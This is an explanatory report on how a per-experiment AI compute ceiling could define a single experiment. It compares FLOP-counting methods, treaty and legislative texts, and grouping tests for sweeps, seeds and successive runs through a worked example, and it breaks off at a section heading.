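# Defining one experiment under a per-experiment AI compute ceiling

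## What a per-experiment compute ceiling limits and how compute is counted

A per-experiment compute ceiling is a rule that allows AI research as long as no single experiment uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). Under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP (ten billion trillion operations), a researcher could test any idea that stays within that limit, but would need permission to test one that exceeds it, or would have to give it up. The rule is one of several proposals to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems by controlling the computing power, or "compute", that goes into them.

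Such a rule is hard to apply because a research project rarely consists of a single computation. A team trains dozens of small models to find good settings, repeats the promising runs, and then trains the best model further. The team may stay under the ceiling all year if each computation counts as a separate experiment, but may exceed it within weeks if they all count as one.

Few texts directly address a compute ceiling on experiments. Most definitions and numbers come from proposed treaties that cap the compute used to train a single model, and from laws that impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold.

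### Why restrict research by compute

The case for restricting research starts from a weakness in limits on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) attributes AI progress mainly to compute, algorithms and data, so a limit on compute alone leaves the other two free to advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on an estimate that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. *The Closing Window* (2026) also says some restriction on research is probably necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months, but it leaves the exact scope open.

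The most obvious way to set that scope is by subject, forbidding research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and allowing the rest, but research is hard to sort this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects regulators to struggle even to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their work than regulators do and most research will probably be a mixture of both (*How to pace the US frontier*). Scher adds that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, which is a problem for any authority that has to approve plans in advance.

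An inspector can apply a compute ceiling without knowing what an experiment is for. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing proprietary details. They argue for using compute to identify models that deserve oversight, but would not use compute alone to decide what a developer must do about the risk. The practical advantages still apply to experiments. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that limits should be hard and as unambiguous as possible, and that compute is much easier to control than the capabilities of software.

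A compute ceiling can slow research only if research needs compute, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so a laboratory has to run bigger tests to find out which ones to keep. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the closest empirical study of the question, provides contrary evidence. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models whose developers published extensive details, and added up the operations used to train all the models in each innovation's original paper. The experiments for the Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would still have allowed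 about half of the innovations.

A quarter of them used almost no FLOP. These mostly reorganize a calculation without changing its result, so checking them doesn't require training a full model. ZeRO, a technique for training one model across many chips, needed the hardware capacity of about 50 H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) but used a negligible number of operations, so no ceiling on total FLOP would have stopped it.

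Barnett's figures leave out failed and unpublished experiments, so the true compute was higher. But researchers under a cap would economize, and could probably have reached the same results with less. Among innovations that used appreciable compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year, and if that continues the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A ceiling that would have allowed most past research could therefore restrict future research more. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

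Barnett asks how many innovations would have survived a limit on training runs, but compares that limit with the total compute for a whole paper. A rule that counted each run separately would have allowed at least as many innovations as Barnett reports, and possibly many more.

### How it differs from other limits

A ban by subject and a compute ceiling forbid different experiments. Suppose a researcher uses 10^18 FLOP to test a new, more efficient way to train general-purpose models. A subject ban would forbid the test, but a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would allow it. The subject ban would allow a drug discovery experiment that used more than 10^22 FLOP, but the ceiling would forbid it unless there were an exemption for such work.

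Unlike a per-experiment ceiling, a limit on finished models counts the compute used to train each model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

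All these limits count the compute used to produce a model, but an experiment often produces no model that anyone keeps. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof estimates that the final training run uses only about 10 percent of a company's research and development compute. The figure is rough because it rests mainly on an estimate for one laboratory in one year, but it shows how much activity a limit on the final model could miss.

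### The basic terms

A model consists of *parameters*, also called weights, which are a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A *run* is one training process that starts from given weights and ends with new ones. Before a run, the developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the weights. A *sweep* is a set of runs with different hyperparameters, done to find the best values.

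Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The *seed* is the number that fixes these choices. Researchers repeat a run with new seeds to learn whether an improvement is real or due to chance. An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models whose outputs or weights the developer combines. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights from which somebody can resume training at any later time.

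### Estimating FLOP

FLOP here always means a total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second in a common number format, would execute about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at full speed for a week.

There are two usual ways to estimate the total for a run, and the European Commission (2025) sets out both in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. The architecture-based method works from the design of the model. For a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the standard approximation is

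FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which makes 4 more. The formula ignores some smaller terms, and for models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, one has to count the active ones.

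PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces a Commission example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula's result.

The hardware-based method works from the machines:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At an H100's peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, those hours would give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the example implies a utilization of just under 50 percent.

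A developer knows the parameters and tokens and can calculate compute from them, but an inspector may find it easier to count chips and hours. The inspector then also has to estimate utilization. Sixteen H100s running for 14.6 days in 16-bit arithmetic perform 10^22 FLOP at 50 percent utilization and 6 × 10^21 at 30 percent, so the same records could put a run at the ceiling or well below it, depending on the estimate.

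Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting compute, but argue that the details are not critical because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. Their argument is reasonable for a threshold that only triggers closer scrutiny. But when a ceiling forbids experiments, the count determines whether those near the limit are allowed, so the rule should name one counting method and state which figure prevails when two methods give different results.

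### Number formats

Computers can store numbers at different levels of precision. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 uses 16, and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but arithmetic faster. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16. If a rule counts all operations equally, switching from FP16 to FP8 roughly halves the training time but doesn't change the count. A rule could instead convert operations to FP16 by bit length, so that each FP8 operation counts as half an FP16 operation. The same switch would then halve the count, and the developer could train on twice as many tokens under the same ceiling.

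Scher and colleagues close this gap in their draft treaty, usually called the MIRI draft after their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They count either the FP16-equivalent operations or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. They do not spell out the conversion, but they weight operations by bit length when measuring chip capacity, and the same weighting makes sense here. On that reading, 8 × 10^21 operations in FP8 equal 4 × 10^21 in FP16, so the higher FP8 figure counts. The same number of operations in FP32 would count as 1.6 × 10^22. Moving from FP32 to FP16 therefore halves the count, but going below FP16 lowers it no further. This is strict on developers who use very coarse formats, because each of their operations counts as much as an FP16 one.

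An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), defined FLOP as 32-bit operations and gave no rule for converting operations at other precisions. Taken literally, a run done entirely in 16-bit arithmetic would contain no FLOP.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

That 2023 treaty, which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil, is now mainly of historical interest. It proposed a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which states would prohibit AI systems, and a Danger Threshold of 10^21, above which they would regulate them. The MIRI draft of November 2025 keeps the figure of 10^24 but attaches it to training runs, and works out the consequences in much more detail:

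| Type of run | Compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Runs below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Prior report, approval and monitoring |
| Smaller runs | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no approval or oversight |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the training compute of several strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure those until a model exists, and by then it may be too late. Because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* favors a cautious limit. A low limit also leaves room for algorithms to improve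 during the one to two years that MIRI imagines would pass before an agreement took effect.

The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues reason that governments cannot stop people from using those models but can prevent large modifications.

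At 10^22 the concern is partly with ordinary users. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s in FP8 at 50 percent utilization, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would not cross the line by accident. Models of this scale had also appeared harmless so far. Above the line, a developer has to hand over the training code, give access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. (A version on the website If Anyone Builds It is looser, and treats 30 days of silence from the authority as approval.)

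MIRI gave less weight to ease of detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centers of about 10,000 H100s or more but might miss smaller ones. Sixteen chips are far below that, so a limit near 10^22 depends much more on records and inspections than on overhead surveillance.

The MIRI draft caps training runs by compute but restricts research by subject. Its article on research covers, among other things, better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. That article contains no FLOP figure, so a forbidden experiment is forbidden however little compute it uses. The draft therefore does not set a per-experiment research ceiling, though it is the nearest worked-out text to one.

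One provision comes close to a per-experiment ceiling. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so nobody could test an unapproved training method above that size without a special exemption. This makes 10^22 FLOP a natural figure for an example.

### A team and a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP

Suppose a law forbids any experiment above 10^22 FLOP. A research team wants to know whether a new training method improves a language model. It first runs a sweep of 40 small runs to find good settings. It then uses those settings to train a larger model five times, each with a different seed. The results look good, so the team continues training the final checkpoint of one of the five runs on another 400 billion tokens. All the runs use 16-bit arithmetic and dense transformers, so the formula applies directly.

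| Stage | Runs | Parameters | Tokens per run | FLOP per run | FLOP for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 40 | 1 billion | 25 billion | 1.5 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Seeds | 5 | 3 billion | 200 billion | 3.6 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Continuation | 1 | 3 billion | 400 billion | 7.2 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^21 |

On 16 H100s at half their peak speed, one run of the sweep would take a little over five hours, one seed about five days, and the continuation ten and a half days. The whole program would take about 46 days.

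Whether the team broke the law depends on which runs count as one experiment, so the team and its inspector could agree on every compute figure and still disagree about the answer. The largest single run used 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the limit, and the sweep as a whole is also below it. The five seeds together exceed it. The final model slightly exceeds it if the 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP used by its starting seed is added to the 7.2 × 10^21 used by the continuation, for a total of 1.08 × 10^22. All 46 runs together used 3.12 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times the limit.

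## Choosing the rule that makes several computations one experiment

The team's inspector needs a rule for deciding which computations count as one experiment. The rule can group computations by the request sent to a computing cluster, the training process, the resulting model, the chain of causes behind a result, or the question the researchers want to answer. Existing laws and proposals use only some of these criteria, and anyone drafting a ceiling on experiments has to adapt the wording of those texts.

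The table applies each test to the team's 46 runs, under the same ceiling of 10^22 FLOP.

| Test | One experiment is | Largest count for the team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Everything a cluster does for one submitted request | 7.2 × 10^21 | Allowed |
| Process | One process that trains one set of parameters | 7.2 × 10^21 | Allowed |
| Model | Everything that contributed to one finished model | 1.08 × 10^22 | Forbidden |
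| History | Every earlier computation that could have affected the result | 1.08 × 10^22 to 3.12 × 10^22, before counting the data | Forbidden |
| Question | All the computation that serves one research question | 3.12 × 10^22 | Forbidden |

The figure for the job test assumes that the team submits each run separately.

### The scheduled job

Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that takes requests from users and assigns chips to them. Under the job test, one experiment is all the computation the cluster performs for one request.

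Cloud providers already hold records of all their customers' workloads. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that these records could be used to estimate the size of a training run. Regulators might need new legal powers to get them. Counting by job also covers everything the chips do, including generating data and evaluating models, which a test based on training can miss.

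But the user decides where one request ends, so the team could avoid breaking the ceiling by submitting its five seeds as five requests instead of one. Long runs also span several jobs for ordinary reasons, since many clusters stop every job after a fixed time and the user resumes from a checkpoint in the next one. With a one-day limit, the team's continuation would become 11 jobs of at most 7 × 10^20 FLOP each.

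A laboratory running 200 H100s at half their peak speed performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day. In about a year of one-day jobs, it could reach the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 without any job exceeding 10^22 FLOP.

The European Commission's hardware-based method avoids this problem by having the provider calculate compute separately for each period in which the number of chips stays constant, then add the results. Job records are useful evidence for this calculation, but a job is a poor unit for defining an experiment.

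### The process that trains one set of parameters

Article II of the MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), as well as "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" and "iterative self-play or curriculum training".

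This wording matters because, under the same article, the parties must assume that unauthorized development beyond the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence. A researcher could face that accusation solely because an inspector decided to add several runs together.

The phrase "any computational process" does not mention hardware, place or duration, so pausing a run or moving it to other machines does not necessarily end it. The definition has no criterion for when a run ends.

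The phrase "optimizes an AI's parameters" limits the process to a single AI. The team's five seeds produce five sets of parameters, so they are five runs. The phrase also excludes any computation that doesn't change parameters, so an experiment that uses 10^23 FLOP to generate text with an existing model is not a training run.

Gradient-based methods calculate which way to adjust each parameter. The "other" methods would include evolutionary search, which makes many randomly altered copies of a model, tests them, and makes new copies from the best. One process holds hundreds of sets of parameters at once, and it is unclear whether they count as one AI or hundreds.

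The phrase about hyperparameter searches can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the whole search is one training run, because the definition lists searches as a kind of run. The team's sweep of 40 small models would then be one run of 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and a sweep of 67 would pass 10^22 and need approval from inspectors. On the second reading, each trial is a run because it optimizes its own model, and the phrase only confirms that trials inside a search still count. A search could then include any number of trials of that size without needing approval.

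The wording supports both readings. "An AI's parameters" is singular, which favors counting each trial. But a trial already meets the general definition, so the phrase adds nothing on this reading. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect. The draft also doesn't define "large-scale", which adds to the ambiguity. If only a large search counts as one run, one more trial could be enough to turn dozens of small runs into a single large one.

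The phrase best fits a less common kind of search, in which the trials are parts of one process because the program copies weights from successful trials into failing ones while training continues. The web version at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same sentence, so it doesn't clarify the phrase.

A drafter could count each trial in a search as a separate run unless weights pass between trials. A stricter drafter could count all the trials in one search as a single run.

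Self-play, in which a model learns from games against itself, raises a different problem, which is how much of the activity around the training belongs to the process. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go this way. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the system searched through possible continuations, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A self-play experiment with 2 × 10^19 FLOP of training could therefore involve more than 10^22 FLOP of play. Erben and colleagues would count the play, since the games depend on the model's current state and would be worth much less for training another model. The word "iterative" in the MIRI definition also suggests counting the play, because it treats the repeated rounds of play and training as one run, but the draft doesn't state this.

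The MIRI draft is clearer about stages. It defines pre-training and post-training as separate training runs with separate limits. A developer could use just under 10^24 FLOP for the first and just under 10^23 for the second. The model's total would then be nearly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, above the main limit, although neither run broke a rule.

Neither the definitions in Article II nor the training limits in Article IV include a rule for adding successive runs together. Article II does have a rule for grouping chips, which count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they are networked to work together. The draft's technical body can propose changes to technical definitions, so the parties could add a rule for runs without writing a new treaty.

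Despite these gaps, a researcher can apply the process test before starting, and an inspector can check the result against the code and the machines. But the test may become harder to apply. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous and multi-stage training are making it less clear what counts as a separate training run.

### The finished model and everything that contributed to it

European and American laws start from the model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk depends on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The law's explanatory preamble says more about "cumulative". According to Recital 111, the total covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its deployment. The recital gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. (Synthetic data is training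 material that an AI model has produced.)

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) turns this into a counting rule. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly, but it gives examples:

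| Counts toward the model | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the separate models whose weights the developer combines | Training a larger model from which the new one learns by distillation |
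| Training earlier weights from which the model starts | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Research that helps only through what people learn from it |

The compute used to generate discarded samples also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

By contrast, the Commission exempts failed training experiments, because it does not count compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The exemption also covers "exploratory research projects that result in more efficient training techniques". This is sensible in a law about the risks of a particular model. But a ceiling on research would mainly target such projects, so a drafter who copied the annex would exempt what the ceiling is meant to restrict.

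For the example team, this leaves out about two-thirds of the compute. The final model counts as 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP, made up of the starting seed and the continuation. The sweep and the other four seeds took 2.04 × 10^22 FLOP, none of which counts, because the researchers used those runs only to choose settings and check whether the method worked.

The Commission's guidelines also allow an error of 30 percent in a provider's estimate. The true figure for the team's model could then be anywhere between 7.6 × 10^21 and 1.4 × 10^22. That range includes the ceiling, so the estimate alone could not show whether the model was legal. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

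California's shorter law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total "shall include" computing for "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The bill doesn't mention synthetic data, trial runs or abandoned models. Other computing might count too, because "shall include" doesn't limit the total to the listed items, but a court would have to decide which.

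One part of the California text suits research better because it applies before a model is finished or released. A person becomes a "frontier developer" when they start training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrites the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and repeats California's formula for counting compute. Governor Hochul signed the changes in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version of the act that the Senate passed in 2025 had a cost test based on "the final training run of a model", which excluded earlier experiments from that part of the count.

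These laws also deliberately exclude much research. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Even without such exemptions, a rule about finished models works poorly for research. A team might use 10^23 FLOP to test whether a method works and then delete every checkpoint, leaving an inspector no finished model to assign the compute to.

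The test also determines the count too late. When the team starts its five seeds, it doesn't know which one it will continue. If it later discards the continued model and keeps one of the original seeds, the count falls from 1.08 × 10^22 to 3.6 × 10^21, although the team has used the same amount of compute. A drafter can prevent this by applying the test to the weights at the end of every run, whether or not anyone keeps them. Each total would then include the earlier runs that led to those weights.

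Erben and colleagues tried to make the model test more precise. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their test sometimes gives different results from the Commission's. For example, they recommend leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, while the Commission counts it when the data is private. But they also exclude "discarded branches or failed experiments", so their version misses research computation in the same way.

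### The causal history of a computation

A stricter approach traces a result back to every earlier computation that could have affected it, even across separate runs and models. In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple proposed a rule of this kind, based on the size of a "compute graph", a map of computations and the inputs each takes from others.

Dalrymple would set two thresholds on the size of this graph. Above the lower one, inspectors would have to oversee the computation while it ran, and could pause it. Above the higher one, the computation would be forbidden by default, and an exception would need both a supermajority of an expert board and the agreement of every participating country's representative.

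To find the size of a planned computation, a developer would include everything in its causal history back to before September 2021. If the plan is to fine-tune an existing model, that model's training counts. So does the training of any model that may have produced some of the data. The counting is recursive, so the developer also includes those models' inputs, and the inputs of those inputs.

Tracing all this would often be impossible, so Dalrymple added a safe harbor. A developer can stop tracing if every starting value is either random or made by joining, in random order, data that provably existed before September 2021. Data that old cannot contain the output of later AI models. The random order presumably prevents anyone from hiding newly computed information in the arrangement.

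Outside the safe harbor, the test can produce very large totals. Suppose the example team collects its training text from the web in 2026. Some pages will contain text written by chatbots, and training a single chatbot may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Every experiment on that text would exceed a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, even one that ran for a minute. By contrast, the Commission ignores public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from the rest of the web.

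The safe harbor also has a loophole. The team's sweep may have found that the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is 0.0003, a number that certainly appeared in documents before 2021. Taken literally, the safe harbor might let the team use that number without counting the 6 × 10^21 FLOP used to find it.

Anthony Aguirre describes a similar method in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. The method traces back from an output of an AI model and includes every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to believe it had no effect. The tracing stops where a person "has provided a significant change to the input". Aguirre intended the method for a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training a model, which is 100,000 times the example ceiling.

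This differs greatly from the model test in the case of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. If a team uses 10^21 FLOP to train a small model on the answers of a model that took 10^25 FLOP, Aguirre counts both, for a total of just over 10^25. The Commission counts the small model's training and, if the answers are private, the compute used to generate them, but leaves out the 10^25. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models and the final version dropped them.

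Aguirre's cut-off at human input makes the method more workable, but it has an odd effect on research. Trials that a person judges and discards don't count toward the model the team keeps. If the team's researchers look at the sweep and choose the settings themselves, the final model's total is 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP. If a program chooses the settings, the sweep becomes part of the model's causal history and the total rises to 1.68 × 10^22. If the program also compares the five seeds and picks one to continue, all 46 runs count and the total is 3.12 × 10^22.

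The chips do the same work in all three cases. A laboratory could lower its total by having an employee approve each choice the software recommends, and an inspector would have to decide whether that approval was a real judgment. A laboratory could exploit the Commission's exemption for lessons learnt by humans in the same way.

The causal test would also restrict work that uses very little compute. Suppose a safety researcher trains a small program to detect deception from the internal signals of DeepSeek-V3. Training the detector may need less than 10^15 FLOP, but the test would also count the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-V3. Under a low ceiling, nobody could do this research without an exemption. The test makes sense when the aim is to stop people from using strong models to build other strong models, but it forbids too much to be a general definition of one experiment.

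### The research question or declared purpose

Researchers would probably define an experiment by the question they want to answer. A rule could do the same and treat all the computation that one organization performs to answer one stated question as a single experiment.

The example team's question is whether the new training method improves a language model. The sweep, the seeds and the continuation all help to answer it, so they count as one experiment, which used 3.12 × 10^22 FLOP. This total doesn't depend on how the team submits its jobs, which model it keeps, or whether a person or a program picks the settings. It includes failed runs, which can teach researchers as much as successful ones.

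The question test treats runs that serve different questions as separate experiments. Its weakness is that the team can choose how broadly to phrase a question. It could declare one experiment on good settings, another on whether the method works, and a third on whether longer training helps. The largest of these, the five-seed test of the method, would still exceed the ceiling at 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. To get below it, the team would have to claim that repeating a run with a new seed answers a new question, which few inspectors would believe. A more careful team could test the method on English text with two seeds, on computer code with two and on mathematics with one, and call these three separate questions, perhaps correctly. None of the three would take more than 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

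Some runs also serve several questions. If another team later uses the results of the sweep, the rule has to specify whether the 6 × 10^21 FLOP counts toward the first experiment, the second, or both, or is split between them. Counting it toward both is simplest and gives nobody a reason to hide the connection, but it leaves the second experiment less compute for its own runs.

Laws and proposals already refer to purpose, but they use it to grant exemptions. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, the technical body can authorize larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The report a developer files before exceeding 10^22 FLOP need not include the question the run is meant to answer, although the technical body can request more documents.

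Under a question test, the team would have to register that information before the first run. If it could write its question afterwards, it could draw the boundaries between experiments to get the lowest totals. Even with advance registration, an inspector would have to understand the research well enough to recognize two versions of the same question. Much of the appeal of a compute ceiling was that inspectors wouldn't have to make such judgments. The question test brings some of them back, although the inspector only has to decide whether two runs belong together, not predict whether the research is dangerous.

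### A procedure for choosing

The right test depends on what the drafters want the ceiling to prevent.

1. Write down the event that the ceiling should prevent, before choosing any wording.
2. If the danger is a single very large training process, use the process test. State whether a hyperparameter search is one process or many, and whether data generated during training counts.
3. If the danger is a capable model, however many steps it takes to build, use the model test. Apply it to the weights at the end of every run, so that deleting a model doesn't reduce the count.
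4. If the danger is that developers will use strong models to produce others, use the history test. Include a starting date, a safe harbor for old data, and an exemption for studies that only examine an existing model.
5. If the danger is the discovery of better training methods, use the question test, because a discovery can survive as knowledge after the team has deleted every model. Require the team to register its question before the first run.
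6. Check that a researcher can calculate the count in advance and that an inspector can reproduce it from records. If either is impossible, make the process test the basic unit, and list the situations in which separate processes count together.

A ceiling on research mainly concerns the discovery of better methods, so the fifth step fits best in principle. In practice, most drafters will probably settle on the sixth, because few inspectors could police the boundaries between research questions across a whole industry. Job records are useful at every step as evidence of what the chips did.

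## Counting hyperparameter sweeps, repeated seeds and ensembles

A rule that uses one training process as its basic unit needs a list of cases in which separate processes count together. Most are parallel runs for sweeps, repeated seeds or ensembles. Each type carries a different risk, so one counting rule will not suit them all.

### Sweeps

The simplest sweep is a grid search, in which a researcher picks a few values for each setting and trains a model with every combination. The example team's 40 trials could come from four learning rates, five batch sizes (the amount of data the model processes between adjustments) and two mixtures of data. Each added setting multiplies the number of trials, so testing three values of one more setting would turn 40 trials into 120. In a random search, the researcher fixes the number of trials and draws the settings for each one at random. This often works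 better because only a few settings matter much, and a random search tests more values of them. Forty random trials would test 40 learning rates instead of the grid's four.

With either method, the trials do not affect each other while they run. If C₁ to Cₙ are the compute of the n trials, a rule could count the sweep in three ways:

Largest trial = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)

Sum of trials = C₁ + … + Cₙ

Chosen trial plus a share = C_chosen + s × (sum of trials − C_chosen)

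The rule has to set the share s. The table uses 10 percent. It also shows the count if the rule adds the sweep to one of the team's larger runs, since the sweep was run only to find settings for those runs.

| Rule | Sweep alone | Sweep and one larger run | Sweep trials that fit under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest trial | 1.5 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^21 | No limit |
| Sum of trials | 6 × 10^21 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 66 |
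| Chosen trial plus 10 percent | 7.35 × 10^20 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 657 |

Counting only the largest trial is easy, but it puts no limit on the number of trials. A laboratory could run a thousand trials of just under 10^22 FLOP each and use almost 10^25 FLOP without breaking the rule.

A similar choice arose in AlgoPerf, a benchmark that ranks training algorithms by how quickly they bring a model to a set accuracy. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) sets up two competitions. In one, the organizers try 20 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and score only the fastest trial. The other 19 trials don't count toward its time, but no algorithm gets more than 20. In the other competition, an algorithm has to find its own settings and the time this takes counts, but the time limit is three times as long.

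A ceiling would work whether it counts only the largest trial in a sweep or all of them. If only the largest trial counts, the rule also needs a maximum number of trials. With a maximum of 20, each using up to 10^22 FLOP, a sweep could use up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If all trials count, the drafters may want to set the ceiling higher than they would for a single run.

The share rule is a compromise for people who think a search contributes to the result, but not enough to count all of its compute. Its main weakness is that no research establishes what the share should be. At 10 percent, a sweep can use almost ten times the ceiling. It may also be unclear which trial is the chosen one, as with the example team, which takes its settings from the sweep but keeps none of the 40 models.

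For a ceiling meant to slow the discovery of better methods, the sum is the best of the three. It counts the failed trials that researchers learn from, and an inspector can calculate it without knowing which trial won. It needs a limit on how far back the count goes, because almost every setting in use comes from an earlier search. In AlgoPerf, Dahl and colleagues let entrants use one default setting for all tasks, even if finding it took a lot of compute, but forbid them to look up the best settings for a particular task. A ceiling could likewise exclude the compute used to find published, general-purpose defaults and count any search on the model under study.

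### Stopping weak trials early

Many searches do not train every model to the end. In successive halving, all the trials start with a small budget, and only the best ones receive more. Suppose the team trains its 40 models on 5 billion tokens each and continues only the best ten to 25 billion. The sweep then takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^21. Under the sum rule, the team could run about 166 trials of this kind instead of 66. However, successive halving may drop a model that learns slowly at first but would have finished ahead.

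AI agents now run many such searches, and they miss large savings. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave agents recorded training runs to replay on simulated GPUs (the chips that do the training). One task was to decide which of nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, met a standard for speed and accuracy. Replaying all 50 available runs would take 70.6 GPU-hours, but 15.4 were enough because eight of the nine optimizers could be ruled out within half an hour. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end and gave the right answer, but more than three-quarters of the computation was unnecessary. Pakhomov and colleagues selected their tasks because agents waste time on them, so the typical saving is probably smaller. According to *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which describes an agent that improves language-model training, aborting weak experiments increases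 sample efficiency by up to 2.4-fold.

A sum rule would therefore restrict research less than the number of trials suggests, because it gives laboratories a reason to stop wasteful trials early. The count should include the compute a trial used before it stopped. Otherwise a team could stop every trial just before the end, have none of that compute counted, and resume the best trial from its checkpoint.

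### Population-based training

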